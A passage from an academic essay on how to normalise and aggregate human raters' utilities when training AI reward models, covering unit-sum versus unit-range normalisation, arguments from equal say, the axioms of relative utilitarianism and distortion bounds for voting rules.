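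The philosopher Daniel Hausman gave an argument for why shares should matter more than amounts that doesn't appeal to fairness. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he starts from the view that a person's welfare consists in how far the world matches their preferences, whatever they feel about it. If two people are both at the very bottom of their preference rankings, the world matches neither person's preferences to any degree, so neither can be worse off than the other. The same reasoning applies at the top. If preferences also have measurable strengths, with an upper and a lower limit, Hausman thinks the only correct way to compare people is to put everyone's bottom at 0 and everyone's top at 1.

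Hausman gives the most direct argument from preferences to shares of possible satisfaction, but he doesn't recommend using the rule it leads to. He thinks the rule's implications are so implausible that we should reject the view of welfare behind it. For example, people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, because their actual lives sit lower on a longer scale. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule's uniqueness fail. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people could undermine other plausible theories too.

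Even if Hausman's rule were right, it wouldn't justify a developer rescaling each rater's utilities over a handful of responses. His scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, and he explicitly distinguishes it from a scale that runs between the best and worst feasible options. On the full scale, a slightly less friendly answer is barely worse for a lukewarm rater, while a dangerous bleed is near the bottom of most people's rankings. Rescaling would therefore preserve the patient's higher stakes on the full scale, but not on a scale that covers only responses A and B.

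Luce and Raiffa made a similar objection in 1957. In their example, which Fleurbaey and Zuber recall, a rich person and a poor person are offered small gambles over $1. If winning is the best available outcome for both and losing is the worst, unit-range treats the dollar as equally important to each of them. The lukewarm raters are in the rich person's position. Under unit-maximum, a lukewarm rater who gets A instead of B loses a third of their possible satisfaction, but that third is only 2 points.

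Fleurbaey and Zuber raise another worry about attitudes to risk. Utilities inferred from choices between lotteries reflect how cautious someone is. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 between the same worst and best levels of consumption, a more cautious person has a higher utility at every level in between, and so seems better off with the same consumption. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this odd because people tend to think of risk aversion as a burden.

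Raters would show the same pattern. Imagine two who agree on the best, middle and worst of three responses, with the best scored 1 and the worst 0. The cautious rater would trade a certain middle response for a gamble between the best and worst only if the chance of the best were at least 80%, so the middle response gets 0.8. The bolder rater would accept a 40% chance, so their middle response gets 0.4. It would be strange to conclude that the cautious rater gets twice the satisfaction from the same text. Unit-sum also gives the bolder rater about 1.3 times the cautious rater's weight, because it divides the bolder rater's utilities by 1.4 and the cautious rater's by 1.8.

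### Equal say

The third reason probably has the widest appeal. Aziz writes that giving every voter one unit of utility to spread over the alternatives is akin to giving each of them one vote and an equal say. Without normalisation, maximising the sum of utilities favours voters with the largest numbers, while maximising the minimum utility favours those with the smallest. The argument requires both the moral claim that raters are owed an equal say and the measurement claim that equal utility totals give them one.

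The claim about measurement is weaker than the comparison with voting suggests. Two lukewarm raters outvote the patient when everyone has one vote, but under unit-sum it takes six, because each lukewarm rater casts 0.6 of a vote for B and 0.4 for A, a net 0.2 for B. A contented rater adds a net 1/81 of a vote for B. Aziz also cites Adjusted Winner, a procedure for dividing goods in which two parties each distribute 100 points over the disputed items. Those parties know their budget and decide how to allocate it. A rater who simply reports liking nine responses out of ten hasn't decided to spread a budget thinly, and may not know that normalisation has done so.

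*Statistical normalization methods* proposes a more exact definition of equal say. One of its two approaches uses voting power, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. The paper is mostly about moral theories, but the idea carries over to raters. A rater's voting power is the chance that giving them a tiny amount of extra weight would change which response wins, when nothing is known about the other raters. Only normalising by the mean difference, the average gap between a rater's utilities for two responses, makes this chance equal for everyone.

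But some changes matter more than others to the rater who brings them about. Counting both the likelihood of a change and the rater's gain from it leads to variance normalisation. This is the paper's preferred version, and the abstract concludes that it most plausibly gives "all individuals or theories" equal say. Neither version implies equal totals, so a developer who starts from equal say and thinks through what it means is more likely to end up with z-scores than with unit-sum.

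What raters are owed is a harder question, because utilitarians have their own idea of equality, which Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, describes as giving equal weight to equal interests. On this view, one point of the patient's utility counts as much as one point of anybody else's. The patient has more influence over the ibuprofen question because the patient has 45 times as much at stake, and nobody is treated unequally. Equal say is compatible with this principle only when everyone's stakes are the same. Lehtinen sides with the utilitarians, at least about voting, and takes it as obvious that the strength of people's preferences matters when judging an outcome.

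*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) proposes that nobody should be bound by a commitment they didn't authorise, and that each person's standing to decide should be weighted by their stake in the outcome. Taken literally, this requires unanimity, which would let a single lukewarm rater block the warning. Farzulla also describes a relaxed version, in which a decision needs the consent of people who together hold some fraction of the total stake. If that fraction is just over one half, and each rater's stake is the gap between their two utilities, it takes 46 of the near-indifferent raters to outvote the patient, the same as with no rescaling. However, Farzulla allows stakes to count only after someone has calibrated them to a common unit, and a developer who could do that would not need to normalise.

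This suggests a more modest defence of equal say. *Statistical normalization methods* points out that someone may normalise without believing that everyone's scale is the same. If there is no fact about how two people's utilities compare, or no way to find out, a common scale can still be the basis of an equitable agreement. Even when one person's preferences really are much stronger, one might want to limit their influence. The paper's example is a "utility monster", somebody whose preferences are so extreme that they would otherwise decide everything.

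Unit-sum normalisation treats raters with strong preferences the same whatever their reasons, but whether limiting someone's influence seems fair depends on why they care so much. Few people would want to limit the patient's influence over a warning about bleeding, though it is easier to accept limiting the influence of a rater who cares 45 times as much as anyone else about exclamation marks.

### Whether raters are the kind of people who get a say

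*Statistical normalization methods* raises the objection to equal say that people can be treated unfairly but theories can't. This counts against giving moral theories equal say, but it seems to support giving it to raters, who are people. Yet not everyone who contributes to a decision has a claim to share in making it, as with a witness, who doesn't vote on the verdict. Coyne describes three roles for raters: extensions of the designers' judgement, sources of evidence and holders of authority. These roles lead to quite different conclusions about equal say.

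Coyne finds the first role in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, where the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They preferred applicants who agreed with them, and treated agreement below 75% as grounds for a soft rejection. Raters in this role have no say to equalise, since the designers may overrule any of them. Rescaling may still help if the raters are all trying to report the same view but use the slider differently. It should then be judged by how well it predicts what the designers would have said, and by that test there is no special reason to choose unit-sum. The patient's stake likewise matters only if the designers think it does.

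Raters who supply evidence about facts should count according to what they know. One of Coyne's examples is whether a language model has given the right dose of a medicine, and the ibuprofen question is very similar. On this view, no number of raters with weak preferences should outvote someone who knows that the combination is dangerous, because liking B's tone isn't evidence about the risk of bleeding. The patient may still deserve extra weight, but for knowing about warfarin rather than for having more to lose. Coyne notes that often only the people affected can anticipate how a decision will harm them.

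Giving every rater the same total can make a bad answer win. Suppose a pharmacist reads ten answers to a medical question and correctly gives nine of them the top mark and one a zero. A misinformed rater gives the top mark to the wrong answer and zero to the other nine. With the raw marks, all ten answers would tie. Unit-sum normalisation shrinks each of the pharmacist's top marks to 1/9, because the pharmacist correctly approved nine answers, but leaves the misinformed rater's single top mark at 1. The wrong answer therefore wins with a total of 1, against 1/9 for each of the good ones.

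Other raters are more like respondents in a poll, supplying evidence about what a community thinks, for instance about whether a phrase is offensive. Coyne recommends passing on the percentage who say yes instead of a single majority verdict, because the developer wants to learn how opinion is spread. Each respondent normally counts once because this makes the estimate accurate. Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that their sample missed, and nobody objects that this denies the other respondents an equal say. If the developer wants to know how strongly the community feels, forcing everyone's utilities to have the same total could erase that information.

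Finally, raters may hold some authority of their own. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature" and thinks this role suits questions such as whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. Members of a legislature usually have an equal say, so Aziz's third reason is strongest here. But Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative selection of the population and that the designers have agreed to let them decide. Contractors whom a company screened for agreement with its own researchers meet neither condition.

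Even when raters have real authority, equal totals aren't the obvious choice. Coyne starts from majority rule for pooling such raters, which people may accept when they lose because they will have other chances to be in the majority. Coyne also allows that a minority group with very different preferences might deserve additional weight. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, is another example of the authority role. It models each annotator separately, and whoever uses the system chooses which groups should determine the result and in what proportions. That person can be asked to defend the weights, whereas under unit-sum the weights depend on how many responses each rater happened to like.

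Coyne warns that developers who claim to defer to raters while keeping control can make responsibility for a harmful output appear to shift to people who never had any power over it. Normalisation could contribute to this. A company might choose the raters, write their instructions and discard the outliers, then make the arithmetically true claim that everyone had an equal say.

### Utility as the probability of liking

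Unlike the others, Aziz's fourth reason reinterprets the numbers. A utility of 0.6 might measure how certain it is that a person will like an option. The utilities would then sum to one because probabilities do, without being rescaled.

This interpretation has an advantage because probabilities already share a scale. A 60% chance means the same for the patient as for anyone else, whereas 60 points on a slider may not. But probabilities are guaranteed to sum to one only when exactly one of the possibilities will come true, and a rater can like several responses or none. If a rater has a 90% chance of liking A, an 80% chance of liking B and a 70% chance of liking C, the probabilities sum to 2.4, which is the expected number of responses the rater will like.

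Dividing by 2.4 would remove the advantage. A second rater with chances of 9%, 8% and 7% has a total of 0.24, and after the division the two raters look identical, at about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. Yet the first will probably like whatever they get and the second almost certainly won't. The raw probabilities have a clear meaning when added across raters, since the total for each response is the number of raters expected to like it. A developer who trusts this interpretation should therefore add up the raw probabilities, although the total still counts mild liking the same as desperate need and so wouldn't protect the patient's stake.

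The probabilities do sum to one if they refer to a rater's favourite, since each rater has exactly one favourite when there are no ties. Adding them across raters then gives the expected number of people who would put each response first. This is plurality voting with uncertain votes, and it has plurality's main defect of ignoring everything below first place. A rater who is certain of valuing three responses at 100, 99 and 0 contributes 1, 0 and 0. Dividing that rater's utilities by their sum gives about 0.50, 0.50 and 0, so unit-sum utilities are not in general the probabilities of being the favourite.

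A lukewarm rater's normalised scores could be probabilities. Dividing 4 and 6 by 10 gives 0.4 and 0.6, and perhaps this rater is unsure which response is better and would pick B six times out of ten. It then takes six such raters to outvote the patient, as in the table. But a rater can be nearly indifferent without being unsure. If they know for certain that they slightly prefer B, then B is their favourite with probability 1, and two such raters are enough. The difference between six and two comes entirely from how certain the lukewarm raters are of their preference, although the patient stands to lose 90 points in both cases.

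## What the axioms of relative utilitarianism support

Sen objected that several rescalings look equally fair. Economists have tried to answer this objection by stating axioms that any acceptable rule for pooling preferences should meet, then proving that only one rule meets them all. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) proved the best-known theorem of this kind. The theorem supports relative utilitarianism, which sums unit-range utilities, rather than unit-sum normalisation.

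There seems to be no comparable theorem for unit-sum. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) lists six earlier papers that derive relative utilitarianism from axioms, and it defines the rule using utilities scaled to a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. None of the seven reasons Aziz collects is such a theorem either. The proofs for unit-range are still useful to someone considering unit-sum, because they show which axiom unit-sum violates.

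### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, requires that society's comparison of any two options depend only on how individuals rank those two (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*).

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example of what this excludes. Alice's utilities for three actions are 1, 0 and h, and Bob's are 0, 1 and h. For any h strictly between 0 and 1, both rank the third action second, so the axiom requires the same group ranking for every such h. But when h is 0.95, the third action is nearly ideal for both, and when h is 0.05, it is nearly the worst for both. The summed utilities are 1, 1 and 2h, so the third action wins when h is above 1/2.

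Arrow himself saw that comparing intensities needs the information this axiom excludes. In a passage that Dhillon and Mertens quote, he considered what would justify saying that A prefers x to y more strongly than B prefers y to x. Their choices between x and y show only that they disagree. The evidence has to come from how each of them compares x and y with other options, so Arrow concluded that any rule that uses it must violate independence.

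Dhillon and Mertens accept that conclusion and weaken the axiom. According to the abstract of *Relative Utilitarianism*, they mainly remove the requirement that society ignore how intense people's preferences are. The weakened axiom concerns only redundant options. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the other options. If people change their minds about a redundant option and it stays redundant, society's ranking of the other options must stay the same. When preferences are over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and similarly weakened versions of Arrow's other axioms.

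### How the weights become equal

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule more simply, starting from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every individual's preferences over lotteries, and society's too, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose also that society favours any change that somebody favours and nobody objects to. Then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which may differ for every combination of preferences.

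Börgers and Choo imagine a planner whose choices reveal the weights. Shift one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst option to her best, and ask how many points the planner would have to shift from Ben's best option to his worst to cancel the gain, if nobody else cares. Three axioms restrict this exchange rate:

- Separability makes the rate depend only on Ann's and Ben's preferences. The planner can't give Ann extra weight because her views are unusual, as someone protecting minorities might.
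- Invariance keeps the rate the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. If the theorem covers a rich enough variety of preferences, each person's weight must then be constant, so the planner can't mark Ann down for bad taste.
- Anonymity treats everyone alike, which makes the weights equal.

Unit-sum violates invariance even when each rater's worst response is set to zero. The theorems take only preferences as input, so they don't apply if the zero points are arbitrary. With the worst response at zero, unit-sum is the same as unit-range with each rater weighted by one over the total of that rater's 0-to-1 utilities. It satisfies separability and anonymity, because the weight depends only on the rater's own preferences and the formula is the same for everybody.

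Suppose rater 1 values response A at 100 and B at 0, and rater 2 values A at 0 and B at 100. Both consider response C exactly as good as a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B, so C is worth 80 to rater 1 and 20 to rater 2. Dividing each rater's values by their total, 180 for rater 1 and 120 for rater 2, makes B beat A by 0.83 to 0.56. If both raters then decide that C is only as good as a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of B, the totals swap and A beats B by 0.83 to 0.56, although neither rater has changed their mind about A or B. C comes second both times. Under unit-range normalisation, A and B tie before and after the change.

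A defender of unit-sum could reject the axiom and say that rater 1, by liking C, has used part of a fixed total of utility on it. But it's hard to see why liking a response that doesn't win should reduce a rater's influence over the choice between the other two.

Brandl's proof shows that, without the axiom about redundant options, each person's weight can be any positive, continuous function of that person's own preferences. Unit-sum with the worst response at zero has this form, but so do infinitely many other rules, and the remaining axioms give no reason to prefer it.

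Brandl's main result covers people who disagree about probabilities as well as values. The rule it supports averages their beliefs and adds their 0-to-1 utilities. One of the axioms, monotonicity, lets a new member break a tie between two actions, provided that the newcomer's beliefs don't differ from the group's in a way that matters to those actions. Brandl includes the proviso because people can favour the same action for incompatible reasons. This seems relevant to raters, whose scores often mix factual beliefs with tastes. A rater may give a high score to a response that omits a drug warning because they think the drugs are safe together, or because they dislike warnings. Brandl's rule requires beliefs and utilities as separate inputs, and a single score doesn't separate them.

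### Two equally strong, opposed preferences

Karni and Weymark add just one axiom, impartiality, to Harsanyi's theorem. If one rater prefers p to q, another prefers q to p equally strongly, and everybody else is indifferent, the axiom requires society to be indifferent too.

The axioms measure the strength of a rater's preference by chances of getting their favourite option instead of their worst. Suppose the first rater considers p as good as a 70% chance of their favourite and q as good as a 40% chance, while the second considers p as good as a 60% chance and q as good as a 90% chance. The first prefers p by 30 percentage points and the second prefers q by the same amount, so society must be indifferent between them. By Harsanyi's theorem, society maximises a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, here scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.3 times the first rater's weight must equal 0.3 times the second's.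 Their weights are therefore equal, and the same argument works for any other pair of raters.

The proof is so short because the definition of strength already contains the 0-to-1 scale. If we measured strength in unit-sum utilities instead, with a fixed zero, the same steps would give everybody's unit-sum utilities equal weight. Karni and Weymark offer three defences of their measure, mainly against alternatives such as taking square roots:

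1. A difference in probability is a natural measure of intensity.
2. Expected utilities are simple to calculate.
3. Two claims of equal strength remain equal when one mixes p and q in different proportions.

Only the first favours unit-range over unit-sum, because the other two hold for any scale of the form au + b. So impartiality can't decide between the two normalisations until we have decided what makes two preferences equally strong.

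Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is a normative judgement. Their measure treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and they cite Robbins in support. In the ibuprofen example, if A and B are the only options, the patient's preference for the warning and a lukewarm rater's preference for a friendlier tone both have strength 1. Impartiality then requires society to be indifferent between satisfying the patient and satisfying that rater. Karni and Weymark also discuss Raschka's similar 2023 axiom, which takes comparisons of well-being from outside the model. That axiom would reflect the patient's much larger stake, but only if the developer already had those comparisons.

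### Whether context should matter

*Quantifying Inefficiency* notes that Arrow called the 0-to-1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951. He objected that adding or removing an option that is worse for everybody can change how the others rank, because it can move the bottom of someone's scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* avoids this by measuring each person's range only over Pareto-efficient options, those where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

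Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, reply that we sometimes need context to make a good choice. They borrow an example from the economist Pearce, who argues in *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) that imposing independence of irrelevant alternatives was a mistake. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we consider only how the children rank x and y, x wins four to one, yet nearly everybody would choose y.

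Peitler and Schlag add four options that aren't available but could have been. In each, a different one of the first four children dies, so the bottom of every child's scale is now their own death. If toys count equally and death counts as zero, moving from x to y lowers the utility of each of the first four by about 0.001 and raises the fifth's by about 1.

Peitler and Schlag develop two rules from this idea, which correspond to the narrow and broad versions of unit-range normalisation. The menu-contingent rule sets each person's 0 and 1 by the options currently available, and the setting-contingent rule sets them by every option that could arise. The kindergarten case supports only the setting-contingent rule, because when x and y are the whole menu, the menu-contingent rule gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1. To support the menu-contingent rule, they rely on Sen's example of a polite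 guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two.

If death is a genuine zero, unit-sum does better than the menu-contingent rule here. With only x and y available, their normalised utilities differ by 1/2,001 for each of the first four children and by 1 for the fifth, so y wins and no hypothetical deaths need to be added to the menu.

However, Peitler and Schlag's defence of context doesn't extend to unit-sum in general. Their axioms treat an option as irrelevant if each person considers it as good as some lottery over the remaining options (possibly a different lottery for each person). Such an option lies within everyone's existing range, and the axioms require that removing it leave the ranking of the rest unchanged. Response C in the example with two raters is such an option. Unit-sum produces a tie between A and B alone, and adding C breaks it. Someone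 can therefore accept that extreme options should affect the scale and still object to a rule in which every middling option affects it too.

Peitler and Schlag also warn that a planner who may choose the context for each application can justify almost anything, so they recommend using one of their two rules. They think the menu-contingent rule suits bargaining and cases where nobody knows what people think of options outside the menu. They prefer the setting-contingent rule for policy, where decisions come one after another and should be consistent. A developer training one reward model for many prompts is in much the same position as a policymaker, but usually has only the information needed for the menu-contingent rule.

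### What would have to be true of raters

The theorems assume a fixed, known set of options. Dhillon and Mertens assume that this set includes each person's best and worst alternative, but a rater's best or worst possible response may never have appeared. With n people, Peitler and Schlag's proofs need at least 2n + 4 options, and other rules satisfy the same axioms when there are fewer than 2n + 1. Börgers and Choo need more than six times as many options as people. For 50 raters, Peitler and Schlag would need at least 104 responses and Börgers and Choo more than 300, while a typical rater sees only a few responses to each prompt.

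With too few responses, these axioms no longer single out unit-range, though it could still be right. *Quantifying Inefficiency* sketches another derivation of relative utilitarianism that works for any number of people and options, but applying the rule still requires knowing the endpoints of each person's scale.

Karni and Weymark, like Börgers and Choo, also assume that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. This can't hold if there are at least as many raters as responses, or if two raters have identical preferences, which is surely common when raters choose between a few responses.

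Each rater must also be able to compare any two lotteries over responses consistently, which scores and pairwise choices don't test. The developer's own ranking must meet the same conditions, and this is a substantial moral commitment. Suppose two raters have exactly opposed preferences over responses A and B. A developer might think it fairest for the model to give each response half the time, and so prefer that policy to always giving either one. Peitler and Schlag show that this preference violates the independence condition for lotteries. Relative utilitarianism ranks all three policies equally, since each has a total utility of 1.

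Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, keeps the 0-to-1 scale but allows for this kind of concern. Nakamura's rules score each option by its lowest weighted sum across a collection of possible sets of weights. If the weights on two raters can be 0.7 and 0.3 or the reverse, a response worth 1 to one rater and 0 to the other scores 0.3, while a compromise worth 0.5 to both scores 0.5. The plain sum treats the two responses as equally good, so someone can accept the 0-to-1 scale and still reject the plain sum in favour of a rule that prefers the compromise.

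Finally, the theorems take people's true preferences as given, so their axioms don't cover mistakes or dishonesty. Under unit-range normalisation, one wrong score can change a rater's whole scale. If a rater means to score three responses at 60, 50 and 40, the gap between the first two is 0.5 after rescaling. If they accidentally enter 0 instead of 40, that gap falls to about 0.17, even though the first two scores are correct.

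## Welfare guarantees that rest on the unit-sum assumption

Unit-sum normalisation has no supporting theorem like the one for relative utilitarianism, but computer scientists have proved many theorems that assume it. These theorems concern voting rules that must find an option with high welfare from people's rankings alone. Aziz's sixth reason for normalising is that there is little hope of a reasonable welfare guarantee without it. He calls the assumption "a trick of the trade". His seventh reason is that these guarantees imply another guarantee that doesn't require comparing utilities between people.

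The sixth reason matters most to developers who collect comparisons. A developer with trustworthy scores for every response can normalise and add them directly, and so doesn't need a guarantee that accounts for missing information.

### How much welfare a ranking can hide

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of what a voting rule loses by seeing only rankings. Suppose every rater has non-negative utilities and ranks the options in that order. Write W(x) for the welfare of option x, the sum of everyone's utilities for it. The distortion of a rule f is

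distortion(f) = sup [ W(best option) / W(option that f selects) ],

where sup means the highest value the ratio can reach or approach, over all possible utilities and the rankings they produce. A rule with a distortion of 4 always achieves at least a quarter of the best possible welfare. For a rule that picks at random, the denominator is its expected welfare.

If nothing limits the utilities, the distortion of every deterministic rule is infinite. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, give an example with 100 voters, of whom 50 prefer a to b and 50 prefer b to a. The rankings are symmetrical, so we can assume the rule selects a. If a's supporters value a at 1, b's supporters value b at 100, and everyone values the other option at 0, a has a welfare of 50 and b has 5,000. Replacing the 100 with a million raises the ratio to a million without changing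 any ranking.

The unit-sum assumption caps the ratio at 3 in this election. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes the worst case for a, in which a's supporters are almost indifferent, with utilities of about 1/2 for each option, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0. Option a then has a welfare of 25 and b has 75. Tossing a coin would give an expected welfare of 50, for a ratio of 1.5.

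However, the cap doesn't help b's supporters in the original example. Dividing by the sum turns their utilities of 100 and 0 into 1 and 0, so the two options tie and choosing a appears to lose no welfare. On the original scale, choosing a still loses 99% of the available welfare. Flanigan and colleagues object that the unit-sum assumption rules out decisions that affect some voters far more than others, and they doubt that developers of voting rules can rely on it in practice.

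Distortion can be bounded without normalising utilities if voters are public-spirited, meaning that they give some weight to each option's average utility across everyone. In the example, a's supporters would switch to b if they gave the average a weight of 2%. If every voter has at least some fixed amount of public spirit, the distortion of Copeland's rule, which favours options that win many head-to-head majority votes, stays below a constant however many options there are. But voters need to know roughly how much others stand to gain, so they make the interpersonal comparison themselves.

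Random choice also gives a bound without normalisation. Picking uniformly among m options selects the best one with probability 1/m, so its distortion is at most m. Ebadian and colleagues point out that no rule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor when utilities are unrestricted. Unrestricted utilities therefore make guarantees impossible only for deterministic rules. Randomised rules can still have a guarantee, but the rankings are almost useless to them, since ignoring the rankings does about as well as anything else.

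### Plurality, Borda and the m² bound

Plurality selects the option that the most people rank first. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, show that its distortion under unit-sum is at most m². With n raters, the proof runs as follows:

1. The n first places are spread over m options, so the winner has at least n/m of them.
2. Each rater's m utilities sum to 1, so the rater's favourite is worth at least the average, 1/m.
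3. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m × 1/m = n/m².
4. No option is worth more than 1 to anybody, so no option's welfare exceeds n.
5. The ratio is at most n divided by n/m², which is m².

No deterministic rule improves on order m². *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) gives an example that shows why. In a version with 900 raters and ten responses, nine of the responses are each the favourite of 100 raters, and every rater ranks the remaining response, O, second. If the rule selects O, every rater may value only their favourite, so that O's welfare is zero and the ratio is infinite. If the rule selects one of the other nine, its 100 supporters may value all ten responses equally, at 0.1, while the other 800 raters value their favourite and O at 0.5 each. The selected response then has a welfare of 10 and O has 10 + 400 = 410,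 a ratio of 41. With m responses, the ratio is 1 + m(m − 2)/2.

The Borda rule gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second and so on down to 0. Here it selects O, which gets 8 points from each of the 900 raters, or 7,200 in all, while the other responses average 3,700. Since O's welfare may be zero, Borda's distortion is unbounded even under the unit-sum assumption.

The worst-case bound seems a poor reason to prefer plurality to Borda. A response that everyone ranks second out of ten is probably a good compromise, but Borda's bound is worse because it allows for the remote possibility that all 900 raters consider that response worthless. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, also study average welfare. If each rater's utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from an interval, Borda achieves the highest expected welfare of any rule.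 They call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they consider. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, resolve the conflict between the two rules by letting voters choose probabilistically, an assumption closely related to the Bradley-Terry model.

### How randomising gets to √m

Boutilier and colleagues proved that even randomised rules have a distortion of at least order √m under unit-sum. To see where the square root comes from, take 100 responses and 1,000 raters in ten groups of 100, each group with its own favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 1/10 or less. Suppose the group behind that favourite values nothing else, while the other 900 raters value all 100 responses equally, at 0.01 each. That favourite has a welfare of 100 + 9 = 109, and every other response has 9. The lottery's expected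 welfare is then at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so the ratio is at least 5.7.

Ebadian and colleagues found the first rule that reaches order √m, with a distortion of at most 2√m. Half the time, their rule picks uniformly from all the options. Otherwise, it draws a committee of √m options and picks one member at random. The committee comes from a distribution chosen so that, for every option y, fewer than n/√m raters on average prefer y to everything on the committee.

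Let y be the best option. Any rater who does not prefer y to every committee member likes some member at least as much as y, and any rater who does loses at most 1. The committee members' total welfare is therefore at least W(y) − n/√m on average, so a randomly chosen member has an expected welfare of at least W(y)/√m − n/m. The uniform pick has an expected welfare of at least n/m, which offsets the subtracted n/m, so averaging the two halves gives at least W(y)/(2√m).

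With few options, the constants matter more than the order of growth. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* calculates the distortion of scoring rules, which give points for each place in a ranking. Deterministic scoring rules select the option with the most points, and randomised ones pick each option with probability proportional to its points.

| Number of options | Best deterministic scoring rule found | Best randomised scoring rule | Lower bound for any randomised rule |
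|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

Raters often work with sets of these sizes. A randomised rule that guarantees 40% of the best possible welfare among five responses is an achievement if unit-sum welfare is worth having.

The same paper proves that a worst case always exists in which each rater likes some number r of their top options equally, at 1/r each, and gives the rest zero. Some of the distortion therefore arises because unit-sum gives low weight to people with broad tastes. In the example with 900 raters, the selected response has low welfare because its 100 supporters like all ten responses, so unit-sum gives each supporter a utility of only 0.1 for it. If every rater instead gave 1 to each response they liked, the selected response would have a welfare of 100 and O would have 900, reducing the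 ratio from 41 to 9.

### The bounds under unit-range

Under unit-range, a rater's favourite is worth 1, whereas under unit-sum it can be worth as little as 1/m. Step 2 of the plurality proof then gives the winner a welfare of at least n/m, and plurality's distortion falls from order m² to order m. The example with 900 raters shows that no deterministic rule can improve on order m, because selecting O still risks a welfare of zero and selecting anything else can reduce welfare by a factor of m − 1.

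The best randomised rules have distortion of order √m under both normalisations. The committee proof covers both because it assumes only that each rater values no option above 1 and all the options together at 1 or more. Among randomised rules, unit-sum gives lower distortion only if raters must also have no incentive to misreport their rankings. The best rules that meet this condition have distortion of order √(m log m) under unit-sum and m^(2/3) under unit-range.

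Aziz's sixth reason therefore supports limiting utilities somehow, and for deterministic rules it slightly favours unit-range. Even this preference is weak, because the two bounds measure welfare on different scales, so a smaller ratio on one needn't mean that raters lose less. An assumption also isn't more likely to be true of raters because it makes theorems provable. Boutilier and colleagues list the validity of interpersonal comparisons among their assumptions.

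### Votes as estimates of welfare

Unit-sum does more specific work in a construction by Caragiannis and Procaccia. They consider cooperative software agents, such as rovers on Mars, that can calculate their own utilities but can't afford to transmit them all. Instead of voting for its favourite, each agent votes at random, choosing each option with a probability equal to its utility. An agent's utilities have to sum to one for these probabilities to make sense. The expected number of votes for option x is then

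Σᵢ uᵢ(x) = W(x),

so the vote counts are unbiased estimates of unit-sum welfare.

Suppose 600 raters value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45, and another 400 value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins by 600 to 400, although its total welfare is 330 and B's is 670. If each rater instead votes at random, choosing each option with probability equal to their utility for it, the expected counts are 330 for A and 670 for B. The standard deviation of A's count is only about 12, so B is almost certain to win.

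The noise averages out when raters greatly outnumber options. For n ≥ 3 and n ≥ m, the distortion is at most 1/(1 − ε), where ε = 4√(m ln n / n), provided ε < 1. With five responses, this bound is 1.37 for 10,000 raters and 1.03 for a million. With one or two raters, every randomised way of casting a single vote has a distortion of at least order m. In the hard case, one of two raters is indifferent between all the options and the other values only one. The second rater's favourite is easily the best choice, but it is the sole winner only if the indifferent rater also votes for it. Many prompts in preference datasets have about one or two raters.

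Human raters don't know their utilities precisely enough to randomise their votes in proportion to them. Even if they did, the votes would estimate unit-sum welfare, which may be the wrong total. Suppose the patient on warfarin values the warning at 90 and the friendlier response at 0, while ten lukewarm raters each value them at 4 and 6. The friendlier response wins the expected vote by 6 to 5, but the warning has the higher total utility, 130 to 60, on the common scale assumed in the example.

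The construction needs an upper limit on each rater's total utility, but the totals don't have to be equal. If raters had utilities on a common scale, a developer could divide them all by the largest total and let each rater abstain with the leftover probability. The vote counts would then be proportional to welfare on that scale. Unit-sum normalisation goes further and raises every rater's total to the limit.

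### Approximate Pareto optimality

Aziz's seventh reason answers two complaints about the guarantees so far, that they hold only for normalised utilities and that they compare people. It relies on a weaker version of Pareto efficiency, also called Pareto optimality. For a number α between 0 and 1, an outcome x is α-Pareto optimal if there is no available outcome y such that

α × uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person i, with strict inequality for at least one.

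When α is 1, this is ordinary Pareto optimality. When α is 1/2, no other outcome would give everybody at least twice the utility that x does, and somebody more than twice.

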